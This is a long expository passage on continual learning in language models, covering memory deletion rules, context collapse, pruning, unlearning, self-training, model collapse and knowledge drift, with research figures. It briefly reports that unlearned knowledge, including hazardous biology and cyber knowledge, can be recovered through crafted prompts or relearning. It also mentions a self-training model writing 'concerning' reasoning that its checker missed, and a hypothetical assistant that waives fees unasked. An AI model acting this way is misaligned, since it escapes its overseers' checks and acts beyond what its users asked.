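In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared rules for adding and deleting memories in three agents. One wrote code to answer questions about health records, one planned short driving routes, and one identified attacks on networks of connected devices. Each agent stored past tasks with its own solutions and retrieved the most similar ones as examples for each new task. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

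The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's solution tended to resemble the stored solution, even when that solution was wrong. If the agent then stored its answer, the mistake could spread to later tasks. To measure the effect, the researchers let the driving agent retrieve the same examples but replaced its stored routes with correct ones. Performance improved immediately, and when the agent stored every solution, the gap between the two versions widened as it completed more tasks.

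The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent got right, with the number of stored records in brackets. In "selective addition", a strict check compared each solution with the known correct answer before the agent stored it. The agents in the last three rows combined selective addition with a deletion rule.

| Rule | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed starting memory | 16.9 (100) | 40.5 (180) | 60.3 (100) |
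| Add everything | 13.0 (2,411) | 32.5 (2,125) | 60.0 (1,300) |
| Selective addition | 38.9 (1,012) | 50.9 (1,178) | 63.3 (860) |
| Deletion by use | 39.0 (302) | 50.9 (467) | 61.8 (148) |
| Deletion by usefulness | 42.7 (784) | 51.8 (846) | 67.7 (755) |
| Both deletion rules | 42.9 (248) | 49.8 (323) | 63.5 (82) |

An agent that stored every record performed worse than one that learned nothing new. Being selective about which records to add accounted for most of the improvement. Deleting records by usefulness added another 1 to 4 points. This rule removed a record only if the agent had retrieved it several times and the tasks it was used for had gone badly on average. Deleting records by how often they were used removed 60 to 83 per cent of them and lowered performance by at most 1.5 points.

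This last result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that deletion by use is safe for the allergy note. The scores count every task equally, so a rule can do well by keeping what common tasks need, and even a serious mistake on one rare task would hardly change the average.

The strict check is also hard to reproduce, because a working agent seldom has the correct answer to compare with. When Xiong and colleagues had a language model judge the solutions instead, deletion by usefulness lowered accuracy from 60.7 to 53.1 per cent on network attacks and from 37.0 to 34.0 per cent on driving, because the judge's errors led the system to delete good examples. A studio without a reliable way to check its invoices might do better to delete the notes it rarely uses and pin the ones it must keep.

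### Detail lost through rewriting

A system can also lose information accidentally, when a model rewrites its notes and leaves things out. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, call the extreme form "context collapse". In their example, a model rewrote an agent's whole file of advice after each step as the agent worked on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps such as email. At step 60 the file had 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7 per cent. After the next rewrite the file had 122 tokens and accuracy was 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent the agent achieved with no file.

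ACE, one of the systems compared on Continual Learning Bench, keeps advice as separate items, each with an identifier and counts of how often it has helped or done harm. After a task, a model proposes a few new items, and ordinary software adds them to the list, updates the counts and removes near-duplicates. Since no model rewrites the whole list, one careless summary can't wipe it out.

On AppWorld's standard tasks, ACE scored 76.2 per cent with these small edits and 67.3 per cent without them. Limiting the file's size barely changed accuracy at labelling terms in financial documents, which was 78.6 per cent with a limit of 10,000 tokens and 78.3 per cent with 100,000. Poor feedback did more harm. When ACE learned during the financial test without seeing correct answers, it scored 67.3 per cent, compared with 70.7 per cent for the model alone.

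A later study separates the effect of deletion from that of rewriting. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, gave GPT-5.4 a stream of ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver has to infer a rule from example grids. They varied what the model could do to its memory after each puzzle:

| Permitted changes to memory | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
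| Add, delete and rewrite lessons | 43.2 |
| Add lessons only | 50.0 |
| Add and delete lessons, without rewriting | 64.0 |
| Add lessons without seeing earlier ones | 70.0 |
| Keep the raw records, with no lessons | 76.6 |

Accuracy was 14 points higher when the system could add and delete lessons than when it could only add them. When it could also rewrite them, accuracy fell to the lowest score in the table. Deletion helped because some lessons were harmful. In a simulated online shop, for example, removing one stored procedure raised the success rate because the procedure had led the agent to keep clicking "Next" instead of "Buy Now".

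Rewriting did damage even when the source material was correct. Zhang, Lin and colleagues took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without any memory and gave it the correct solutions to summarise. After repeated updates, it solved only about 54 per cent of the same puzzles. When it summarised all the solutions in one go, it still solved all 19. During the repeated updates, the model had grouped puzzles that needed different methods and dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied, just as the word "hospital" was dropped from the invoice rule.

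ACE's small edits reduce this problem but don't remove it. On simulated household tasks, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 54 per cent of the time without memory, 79 per cent with ACE and 90 per cent with full records of earlier attempts. Claude Haiku 4.5 did better with ACE than with full records on AppWorld, by 74 to 66, so the result depends on the model and the task. Full records also keep growing, so an agent eventually has to compress or delete them. On this evidence, it seems best to keep the original records as long as practical, and to remove whole entries rather than repeatedly reword them.

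### Pruning weights

A network's weights aren't labelled by what they store, so a pruning method has to estimate which ones matter. Magnitude pruning sets the weights with the smallest absolute values to zero, assuming they contribute least. The developer usually then trains the remaining weights a little more to recover lost performance. Zeros save space or time only if the software can skip them, so some methods remove whole layers instead.

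The size of a weight is an imperfect guide to whether it can be deleted. In the three-weight model described earlier, the weights are (1, 1, 2), and the third input is 1 on task B and 0 on task A. Magnitude pruning would remove one of the first two weights, and the model would then give the wrong answer on A. WANDA, a newer method, scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical size (root mean square) of its input. If only 1 request in 100 is for task B, the third input has a typical size of 0.1, so the third weight scores 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, while the others score about 1. WANDA would remove the third weight, and the model would answer 1 instead of 3 on every B request, though it would still be right on the other 99 per cent of requests.

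Pruning can also make room for new learning. PackNet, which Mallya and Lazebnik introduced in 2018, trained an image network on one task, pruned its smallest weights and retrained the rest. It then froze the retrained weights and used the pruned ones for the next task. This prevents forgetting, because later training can't change the frozen weights, but the system has to be told which task it is doing to use the right ones. It also runs out of space. If each task keeps half of what is free, the fifth gets only about 3 per cent of the network. Clearing the temporary experts in Google's sleep framework similarly frees space.

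Large models often have more weights than they need. *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (2025) found that the average scores of OPT-30B and LLaMA-13B, which have 30 and 13 billion weights, hardly changed until pruning had removed 50 to 60 per cent of the weights. The scores of two smaller models, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, fell almost to chance soon after pruning passed 20 per cent. Individual answers can change even when the average score does not.

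*As easy as PIE* (2025) examined the examples on which pruned and unpruned models disagree. Removing 20 to 50 per cent of the weights from BERT, an older language model, generally had little effect on average accuracy but lowered accuracy much more on these examples. Part of this gap arises because the examples were selected for pruning having changed the answer. However, the unpruned models also did worse on these examples than on others, so the damage falls mainly on cases that were already difficult.

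Studies from 2020 and 2022 also suggested that pruning harms under-represented groups most. Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) cite them in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, but their own results on facts suggest the opposite. They tested three models with 8 or 9 billion weights, using pruning and quantization, which stores weights less precisely. On PopQA, which asks about both well-known and obscure subjects, the models lost a larger share of their correct answers about well-known subjects than about obscure ones. When pruning removed 5 per cent of the layers, for example, one model lost about 19 per cent of its correct answers on the most obscure subjects and 38 to 40 per cent on the others. The pattern was less consistent on a second set of questions.

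One possible explanation is that some correct answers about obscure people are lucky guesses based on general patterns, such as that a person is a politician, and pruning might leave those patterns intact. The models started with far fewer correct answers about obscure subjects, and they remained most accurate on well-known facts except under the heaviest compression.

The same experiments strongly support the broader concern about averages. Even mild compression made 22 to 35 per cent of previously correct PopQA answers wrong, and the models often remained fairly confident in the wrong answers. In a test of gender stereotypes, removing 15 per cent of the layers raised one model's preference for stereotyped answers by about 7 points for men and lowered it by about 9 for women, and these changes largely cancelled out in the overall score. So it isn't safe to assume that rare facts always suffer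 most, or that a stable average means little has changed. A developer who prunes the studio's model would have to test the hospital's invoices separately.

### Deleting a fact from the weights

Suppose the client with the allergy asks the studio to erase her medical information. Even after the studio deletes the note, an old catering order may still have "no nuts" beside her name. *MemCut* (2026) tests this problem with 456 invented secrets, each with other records that could reveal it. Across five memory designs, the difficulty of finding all the relevant records was an important limit on deletion. The studio would also have to delete the note from the archive that protects it from accidental deletions.

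If the developer has already trained the model on the note, deleting every file still leaves the fact in the weights. The most certain remedy is to roll back to a version that was not trained on the note, or to detach the low-rank module if it holds everything the model learned from the note. Otherwise, the developer can try unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge without affecting the rest. A common method trains the model to assign the unwanted text a lower probability, the reverse of ordinary training.

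The three-weight model shows why this can fail. Its third weight, 2, holds what it learned from task B. Unlearning could remove that knowledge by setting the weight to zero. But it could also add a fourth weight of −2 with the same input, which would cancel out the third. Either way, the model would again answer 1 on task B, as it did before learning it, so testing its answers wouldn't distinguish the two cases. In the second case, the knowledge is still there, and any later training that moves the fourth weight toward zero will bring it back.

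Real unlearning methods often resemble the second case. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, concludes that they tend to hide knowledge rather than erase it. Specially constructed prompts or a small amount of training on related but harmless material can bring it back. In some tests, knowledge returned after training on separate facts that didn't contain it. Zheng and colleagues' refresher test relied on the same effect. Finding hidden knowledge was a good result in that test, but after unlearning it means the deletion has failed.

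In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) examined models' internal representations instead of relying on their answers. They found that a simple linear calculation on these representations could still recover information about the deleted data after unlearning had apparently succeeded. Models that retained more of this information tended to be more vulnerable to known attacks that reconstruct such data.

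Newer methods make deleted knowledge harder to recover. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) found that existing methods mostly change the dominant components of a model's internal representations, and that later training easily reverses those changes. Its method targets minor components, which are harder to restore. In tests that included hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, less of the knowledge returned after retraining, though this doesn't prove that the method erased it.

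For a system that keeps learning, the risk continues after the developer finishes unlearning, because the next routine update is also further training. The developer should therefore decide before the training step what might need deleting. The client's allergy belongs in a pinned note that the assistant can read and the studio can erase, and the overnight job should leave it out of the practice examples.

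## Can a model improve by training on data it generates itself?

A model that generates training examples from its weights alone cannot add facts the weights don't already encode, such as a client's new address, except by chance. Training on those examples can still improve the model's answers, because models often fail to produce information that their weights encode. Most self-training methods also use more outside information than the name suggests.

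### Sources of improvement

If a developer trains the studio's model on the line "Hospital: PO number on first line", the model mainly learns to complete that line. It may still fail when someone asks which client returns invoices without a PO number, because the note begins with the client and the question asks for it. So the developer has the model restate the note as questions, instructions, consequences and worked invoices, and trains it on all of them. This adds no new facts, but it trains the model to recall the same fact from many different prompts.

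Practice under a checker works differently. Suppose the model lays out the museum's invoices correctly 30 per cent of the time. It writes a large batch of drafts, the checker rejects some, and the developer trains the model on the rest. If the model learns to reproduce the mix of drafts it trained on, then

new odds = old odds × (a / b),

where the odds are the ratio of right drafts to wrong ones, a is the share of right drafts that the checker accepts, and b is the share of wrong drafts that it accepts. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the odds go from 30:70 to 300:70, so accuracy rises to 81 per cent. A second round would take it to 98 per cent. If a and b are equal, the checker is only guessing and accuracy stays the same.

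This assumes that wrong drafts get past the checker at random, which is optimistic. A checker that looks only for the PO number will accept an invoice with the wrong total every time, and further rounds won't reduce that error.

A model can also select among its outputs without a checker, by favouring the answers it gives most often. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the sampling method squares their probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. A right answer with a probability of 0.6 then rises to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.69, and training on the samples makes that increase permanent. But a right answer that starts at 0.4 falls to about 0.31. This sharpening therefore improves accuracy on questions the model usually gets right and reduces it on the others. It may explain a result from Apple researchers that Behrouz and colleagues cite. *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation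 Improves Code Generation* (2026) reported gains from fine-tuning a model on its own samples, drawn with different sampling settings and with no separate teacher.

Self-training on a document therefore differs from self-training with no outside input, because the document can supply facts that the model lacks. The generated text only has to make those facts easier to learn. Without a document or a checker, the model can at best learn to use its existing knowledge and skills more consistently.

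### SEAL: learning to write training material

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained models to write material that other copies of the same model could learn from. In their method, SEAL, the model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", which in the factual experiments is a list of implications and restatements. The software then copies the model and trains a low-rank module on the list. Finally, the copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.

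With θ for the model's weights and SE for the self-edit, the inner part of the method is

θ′ = train(θ, SE),

and the basic reward is 1 if the updated model θ′ does better on the questions than θ, and 0 if not.

The outer part uses these results to teach the model to write better self-edits. In each round, Zweiger and colleagues had the model write five self-edits for each of 50 passages. For each self-edit, they trained and tested a copy of the model three times, making 750 small training runs per round. They then fine-tuned the model on only the best self-edit for each passage. They ran two rounds of this, having first tried GRPO and another common reinforcement-learning algorithm and found the training unstable.

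The rewards have to come from the current model, because the value of a self-edit depends on what the model already knows. For example, a list that taught last week's model the hospital's rule may not teach this week's model anything.

The factual tests used Qwen2.5-7B and SQuAD, a set of passages with human-written questions about them. After training, Zweiger and colleagues tested the method on 200 new passages with 974 questions. The table gives the percentage of questions the model answered correctly without the passage in its context. The right-hand column shows results after the model trained on all 200 passages together.

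| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and the model's implications | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the raw passage made almost no difference, so restating the passage matters. With one passage, about half of SEAL's 14.3-point gain came from adding implications and half from learning to write better ones in a compute-intensive outer loop. With 200 passages, adding implications accounted for 8.3 of the 11.1 points, and the outer loop for only 2.8.

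SEAL's lead over GPT-4.1's material with a single passage is only 0.7 points, or about seven questions, which I think is weak evidence that a small model beat a much larger one. The 4.4-point lead with 200 passages is more convincing. Part of SEAL's gain may come from length, since the training led the model to write more detailed self-edits. Asking for longer self-edits also helped, though the outer loop then added a similar amount on top.

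While SEAL learns to write self-edits, it must be given questions and correct answers with every training passage. Afterwards it needs only the passage. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while it still has the passage in its context, which would let SEAL train on ordinary documents. But a model that misreads a document could write the same mistake into both the self-edit and the test. If the studio's model thought the hospital's rule applied to every client, it would write questions and answers based on that mistake and be rewarded for learning it.

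### Small puzzles and successive edits

Zweiger and colleagues also tried SEAL on the ARC-AGI grid puzzles. Here, the self-edit was a set of training choices rather than a piece of text. The model chose the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, and whether to add variations of the examples, such as rotated or resized grids. The software trained a copy of the model with these settings and checked its answer to a new grid.

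SEAL's success rate was 72.5 per cent, compared with 20 per cent when the model chose settings without SEAL's training and zero when it only saw the examples in its context. The experiment used Llama 3.2 1B, with only 11 puzzles for training and 8 for testing, all chosen because a model of this size could solve them with the right settings. The model made five attempts at choosing settings for each test puzzle, so 72.5 per cent is 29 successes out of 40. Human-chosen settings solved all eight test puzzles. The result shows that a model can learn to choose useful training settings for this narrow set of puzzles, but it gives very little indication of how well the model would do on ARC as a whole.

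The experiment on successive edits is more relevant to continual learning. The model received a stream of passages, trained on a new self-edit for each, and after every update answered questions about all the earlier ones. Its accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined as the edits accumulated, though it did not collapse completely. SEAL's reward did not measure retention of old knowledge, so it did not encourage self-edits that preserved it. Zweiger and colleagues suggest penalising drops on earlier tasks, but calculating the reward would then take more computation. Testing one self-edit already took 30 to 45 seconds, and a full round took about six hours on two high-end graphics processors.

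In the later paper *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) let Qwen3-8B write the instructions for generating training data as well as the data itself. They compared this with two of SEAL's human-written instructions, one asking for implications of the passage and the other for several rewrites of it.

The model's own instructions performed about as well as "implications". When the model also had a record of its best and worst earlier attempts, it did better and briefly reached 45.1 per cent, but "rewrite" reached 50.3 per cent. The instructions also quickly became similar to one another. Cheong and colleagues found that the record made the search somewhat more robust in the short term but could speed up this loss of variety. They suggest rewarding novelty explicitly, because a model given its past successes may just copy them.

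### The dreaming stage of the sleep framework

The second stage of Google's sleep framework is based on SEAL. After consolidation has moved recent knowledge into slower blocks, the model generates practice material, which Behrouz and colleagues call dreams. They changed SEAL to reduce the computation needed to test each self-edit and to encourage the model to combine knowledge it would not normally bring together.

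The model first reads a context and generates several dreams about it. As it does so, the router in each block adds a randomly chosen expert to its usual selection. If the context is the hospital's note, an expert that mostly handles furniture catalogues might influence what the model writes. Most such combinations will probably be useless, but some could lead to a connection that ordinary sampling would miss.

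To choose which dreams to test, the system computes the gradient that training on each one would produce. It keeps the dreams with the highest scores and a few random ones for variety. Behrouz and colleagues define the score as the gradient itself, but a gradient is a long list of numbers, so the ranking presumably uses its overall size. A large gradient suggests that the dream would change the model a lot, but not necessarily for the better, since a false statement about the hospital could produce as large a gradient as a true one.

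The last step is therefore the same as in SEAL. The system fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each selected dream, tests that copy, and gives a reward of 1 if performance improves and 0 if it doesn't. It then trains the model to produce more dreams like the successful ones. Dreaming still needs a test that measures improvement, even though the model generates the practice material itself.

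Behrouz and colleagues repeated SEAL's SQuAD experiment with all the parts of their framework, then removed them one at a time:

| Method | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| SEAL | 46.7 | 43.2 |
| Sleep, four levels | 48.9 | 46.2 |
| Without gradient-based selection | 47.1 | 45.2 |
| Without random experts | 48.0 | 44.7 |
| Without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |

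The full framework beat SEAL by 2.2 and 3.0 points. Removing dreaming lowered scores by 13.2 and 10.0 points, while removing either addition to SEAL lowered them by 0.9 to 1.8. So nearly all the benefit comes from training on useful restatements of the passages, which SEAL already did. With 974 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Comparing methods on the same questions reduces that uncertainty, but I would still want repeated runs before concluding that random experts help.

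The framework's success rate on the eight ARC test puzzles was 80 per cent, compared with 72.5 per cent for SEAL. SEAL's test used 40 attempts. If Behrouz and colleagues used the same number, their framework succeeded three more times than SEAL.

They also argue that consolidating before dreaming makes repeated self-training less likely to erase old knowledge. This is plausible, since consolidation stores new knowledge in added weights. But their main tests of forgetting used consolidation without dreaming, and the 200 SQuAD passages were learned in a single run. Repeating SEAL's test of successive edits, with and without consolidation before each dream, would be a much better check.

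### Which synthetic examples help retention

*Discovery by Dreaming* (Zahn, Evans and Eagleman, 2026) compares three ways for a model to rehearse old material, using a system called DREAMS. "Replay" examples are paraphrases of earlier material, "counterfactuals" are the model's plausible alternative answers to earlier prompts, and "edge cases" are ambiguous or deliberately awkward examples. For the studio, these might be a reworded request for a hospital invoice, the same invoice completed by another route, and a request from a clinic that the hospital owns.

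In an early experiment by Zahn and colleagues, replay alone lowered performance by 21.4 per cent, edge cases alone by 14.8 per cent and counterfactuals alone by 1.0 per cent, while all three together raised it by 7.2 per cent. The experiment had a single random seed and poorly matched conditions. Zahn and colleagues have retracted the size of the combined gain and call the magnitudes hypotheses, although they still regard the pattern as suggestive. The figures are not a sound basis for choosing between paraphrases and edge cases.

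In better-controlled tests, none of the three types had a detectable effect when the examples came from the same domain as the new training. Mixing material from different domains also had little effect at first. With low-rank modules of rank 128, the average effect was within 1.2 points of zero on three models with 8 to 72 billion weights.

The main positive result came from Llama 3.1 8B with a larger module (rank 256), where cross-domain examples raised the overall score by 5.6 points across five seeds. The gain was 10.3 points on robustness tests but only 2.4 on retention, where the confidence interval included zero. About 2.2 points of the overall gain came from the model getting stuck in repetitive text less often. Training for twice as long eliminated the gain, and using ordinary rehearsal for 20 per cent of the added material did not restore it. At the same rank, the method helped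 Qwen2.5-7B in all nine comparisons and harmed Mistral 7B in all nine.

Some evidence suggests that connections between domains matter. When Zahn and colleagues kept the amount of text the same but paired the material at random, the gain on Llama fell to 1.7 points. On GSM8K, a school maths test scored without a language model as judge, the original pairings raised accuracy by 14.5 points. But overall accuracy on that test was lower with rank-256 modules than with rank-128 ones, so the larger module had drawbacks too.

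I think Zahn and colleagues go too far in concluding that consolidation is valuable for discovery rather than for remembering. They acknowledge that replay can reduce forgetting when new training interferes with old knowledge, as it did in the two-weight example. They cite Google's results without dreaming as support for recombining memories instead of rehearsing them, but SEAL got most of the same improvement by restating one passage at a time, with no random experts.

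### Practice on self-written tasks

Code is a good subject for practice without documents because a computer can check the answers. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao, Wu and colleagues had one model write programming tasks and then solve them. The model may have to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples of inputs and outputs.

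The checker is a Python interpreter. It runs each proposed program to find the true output and rejects programs that don't run properly. When the model attempts the task, the interpreter checks its answer, which can show that the model was wrong about what a program does. This provides reliable outside information even though nobody supplies problems or solutions.

The model also gets a reward for writing tasks of suitable difficulty. If s is the share of its attempts at a task that succeed, the reward for writing the task is

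1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1.

A task that the model solves in two out of eight attempts receives a reward of 0.75. Tasks that it always solves receive zero because the model has nothing to learn from them, and tasks that it never solves also receive zero because they may be too hard. As the model improves, it has to write harder tasks to keep getting rewards.

Zhao and colleagues reported that models with up to 14 billion weights improved on separate coding and maths benchmarks. These models had already trained on large amounts of human text and code, so the method did not teach them programming from scratch. A version based on Llama 3.1 8B also occasionally wrote chains of reasoning that the researchers called concerning. The interpreter would not detect these because it checks only whether an answer is right.

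Few office tasks have a checker as dependable as a Python interpreter. One alternative is to start from the answer. Behrouz and colleagues describe π-Play, a 2026 system for training search agents. One part of the system writes questions and records how it constructed them. The teacher model is given that record, while the student model must find the answer without it. The studio's model could similarly start with the hospital's rule, write a request that depends on it, and give the student only the request. If the rule was wrong, though, the record would be too.

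### Model collapse

Model collapse is the strongest reason to doubt that self-training can continue indefinitely. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) describes how models lose variety and accuracy as they train on the output of earlier models.

A finite sample tends to miss rare things. If one invoice in 200 uses a foreign currency, a random sample of 100 invoices will contain none about 61 per cent of the time. A model trained only on that sample won't learn to produce foreign-currency invoices, so its output won't include any for the next model to train on. Later samples can't restore these missing cases and may lose others.

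The same thing happens with a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve. Suppose each generation draws 100 samples from the previous curve and fits a new one to them, using the usual maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance. On average, this estimate is 99/100 of the true variance, because the samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one. After 100 generations, the expected variance is therefore

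0.99^100 ≈ 0.37,

or about 37 per cent of the original.

A typical run does worse than this average, because a few runs whose variance stays high pull it up. The median run ends with only about 13 per cent of the original variance. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects the average, but the median still falls to about 36 per cent, so the biased formula explains only part of the loss. The centre also drifts. With the maximum-likelihood estimate, it typically ends about 0.8 of an original standard deviation from where it started.

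Shumailov and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned successive generations of a language model with 125 million weights, each on text from the one before. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. When they kept a random 10 per cent of the original data in each round, performance declined only slightly. Generated data can also pass on hidden traits, a separate problem from lost variety.

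### Keeping the original data

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) objects that these experiments discard most or all of the old data at every step. In practice, developers usually add generated data to what they already have. The paper proves that, for a simple linear model, adding data this way puts a limit on the error.

Let e be the expected error after training on the original data. If each generation replaces the previous data, the error after n generations is n × e. If each generation instead adds an equal batch and trains on everything, the error is at most

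e × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

which never exceeds about 1.64e. After 100 generations, the error is 100e with replacement and no more than about 1.63e with accumulation. The reason is that each new batch makes up a smaller share of the data. The tenth batch is a tenth of the total, so its random errors shift the model by only a tenth as much. Their effect on the expected squared error is a hundredth as large.

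The researchers also trained small language models on children's stories, and trained other models to generate images and molecular structures. Results got worse over time when they replaced the data, but accumulating it largely prevented the decline.

The proof assumes that the original data is correct and stays in the training set, and that the model has the right form for the problem. It also assumes that every generation trains on the whole collection, which by the hundredth generation is 100 times as large as at the start. An assistant that trains yesterday's weights on last night's practice invoices, or prunes its original notes after summarizing them, is much closer to the case where new data replaces old. Finally, the proof assumes that the truth doesn't change, but a client can change its invoice format at any time.

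### How much real data or checking is enough

Later work suggests that no proportion of generated data is safe for every system. In *Strong Model Collapse* (2025), Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues analysed models trained on a fixed mixture of real and generated examples. They found that even one generated example in a thousand could stop a model from improving as the training set grew.

This result is compatible with that of Gerstgrasser and colleagues because the two use different standards. Accumulating data can keep the error from growing without limit and still leave the model worse than one trained on real data alone. In the linear example, an error of 1.64e is tolerable compared with 100e but still 64 per cent higher than e. For the studio, a small permanent loss might be acceptable if self-training teaches the model something useful. The same loss would matter more to a company training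 a new general model on trillions of words.

A good checker can change the outcome by removing bad examples before training. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2025) studied models that did mathematical calculations and models that summarized news. Both kinds deteriorated when they trained on unfiltered generated data, but even an imperfect checker could prevent this if it distinguished good examples from bad ones well enough. Similarly, improvement in the invoice example requires a to be larger than b.

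It is much less clear that a model can check its own answers for long. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model when its answer to a maths problem matched the answer it gave most often. At first the model improved about as much as one trained with the correct answers, but later the reward encouraged confident, consistent mistakes. This danger follows from the sharpening example, because agreement is useful only where the model is usually right. Behrouz and colleagues also cite two 2026 studies, *Self-Distillation Zero* and *Skill-SD*, which found that naively repeating self-distillation could make training collapse.

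An independent checker also eventually limits how far the model can improve. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) showed that, in a linear model, repeated training on checked data first improves the model but eventually moves it towards what the checker treats as correct. If the checker is biased, the early gains can stop or reverse. A studio that trains its model every night should therefore not rely indefinitely on a language model to check the invoices. Whether the hospital accepted them is better evidence, and it can correct a mistake that the assistant and its checker share.

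## How does stored knowledge drift over many updates?

An assistant that updates itself every night goes through 365 updates a year. Each one may change very little, but together they can cause knowledge drift, the gradual movement of its stored knowledge away from the truth or from what people first told it.

### Four kinds of drift

A note becomes outdated when the facts it describes change. If the hospital starts taking invoices through an online portal in January, the assistant's entry about the first line is wrong from that day, even though nobody has edited it.

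Rewriting can also change a note about something that has stayed the same. "Check the number each quarter" might become "check the number regularly" after one consolidation and "check the number" after another. Each version is a fair summary of the one before, but the assistant can no longer tell from the last one when to check.

Interference is another source of drift, as when training on the museum's invoice format makes the assistant worse at the school's.

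Finally, behaviour can drift while the stored facts stay correct. Suppose clients thank the assistant whenever it waives a late fee. It can still state the fee and when the studio charges it, but it starts waiving the fee without being asked. A test of invoice formats wouldn't detect this.

Of these problems, stale notes are the best documented in a product in everyday use. According to Turing Post, OpenAI rebuilt ChatGPT's memory partly to keep it up to date. The evidence for rewriting errors, interference and behavioural drift comes mostly from experiments. Some of these use commercial models, but with simulated users or tasks that researchers chose.

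### A simple model of repeated rewriting

Suppose an overnight job rewrites every note in a file. On each pass, it corrupts a correct note with probability c and repairs a wrong one with probability r. If w is the share of wrong notes before a pass, the expected share afterwards is

w′ = w × (1 − r) + (1 − w) × c.

The share stops changing when new errors and repairs balance, at

w* = c / (c + r).

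With invented rates of 2 per cent of correct notes corrupted and 10 per cent of wrong notes repaired in each pass, the share of wrong notes would settle at 0.02/0.12, or about 17 per cent. In a file of 600 notes, 100 would then be wrong, and each pass would corrupt 10 of the 500 correct notes and repair 10 of the 100 wrong ones. A file that starts with no errors would be 8 per cent wrong after 5 passes, 12 per cent after 10 and 16 per cent after 30. A file that starts 40 per cent wrong would improve until it reached the same level of about 17 per cent.

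If the job never repairs anything, the share of wrong notes after t passes is 1 − 0.98^t. The share is 18 per cent after 10 passes, 45 per cent after 30 and 87 per cent after 100, and it keeps rising towards 100 per cent. After 10 passes, the two files differ by only 6 percentage points, so the studio might not be able to tell from a short trial which one it has.

The model assumes that every note independently faces the same risks on every pass, that the world stays the same, and that nobody adds or deletes notes. The constant repair rate is probably the least realistic assumption, because a job can repair a note only if it has something to compare it with. In the Mt. Moon experiment, that was the game's log. If the studio deleted its transcripts after 30 days and the job couldn't repair anything older, about 4 per cent of errors would survive 30 nightly passes and become permanent. The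 share of wrong notes would then rise slowly and indefinitely instead of settling at 17 per cent.

Errors can also produce more errors, as when Xiong and colleagues' agents copied mistakes from stored solutions into new ones. If the corruption rate rises by 2 percentage points for every 10-point rise in the share of notes that are wrong, that share settles at about 57 per cent instead of 17. Errors may also occur in groups, for example when a job merges the rules for several clients and drops the same condition from all of them.

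With the rates above, running the job less often only delays the approach to 17 per cent. If notes also go stale, it can leave more of them wrong. Suppose 0.2 per cent of correct notes go out of date each day and the job can repair them at the usual rate. The file then settles at about 18 per cent wrong with nightly passes and about a quarter wrong with weekly passes. Less frequent rewriting helps most when the job has little chance of repairing anything.

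### Thousands of edits to the weights

Researchers have studied repeated updates most closely in model editing, which changes single facts in a model's weights without ordinary fine-tuning. A common approach, "locate-then-edit", first finds the layers that retrieve a fact. It then treats one of their weight grids, W, as a lookup table. The internal representation of a subject, such as the hospital, is the key k, and the grid's output Wk is the value that later layers use to produce an answer. The editor works out a new value v that would lead to the right answer. It then looks for a change Δ such that

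(W + Δ)k ≈ v,

while outputs for a sample of other keys stay as close as possible to what they were.

ROME introduced this kind of edit for single facts in 2022, and MEMIT extended it to thousands of facts at once in 2023. Making edits one after another proved much harder. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* that existing sequential methods commonly break down after a few hundred edits. The models forget earlier edits and can lose basic language skills.

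Liu and colleagues tested 10,000 edits to LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. When the edits were made in sequence, MEMIT and a newer method, AlphaEdit, both failed after 2,000. The models retained far fewer edits and became much worse at judging whether a sentence was positive or negative. When a MEMIT-style method made all 10,000 edits in one batch, the model still worked. So the weights had room for the new facts, and the damage came from adding them separately.

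In the two-weight model, an editor could learn task B and reach the joint solution, (3, −1), without retraining on task A. If it keeps a summary of the inputs it has already used, it can calculate that it must lower w2 by 2 when it raises w1 by 2.

Liu and colleagues derive an update of this kind for language models. It keeps one running matrix that summarises all earlier keys, and they prove that each step gives the same weights as making all the edits so far in one batch. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, so rounding errors can still build up over a long sequence of edits.

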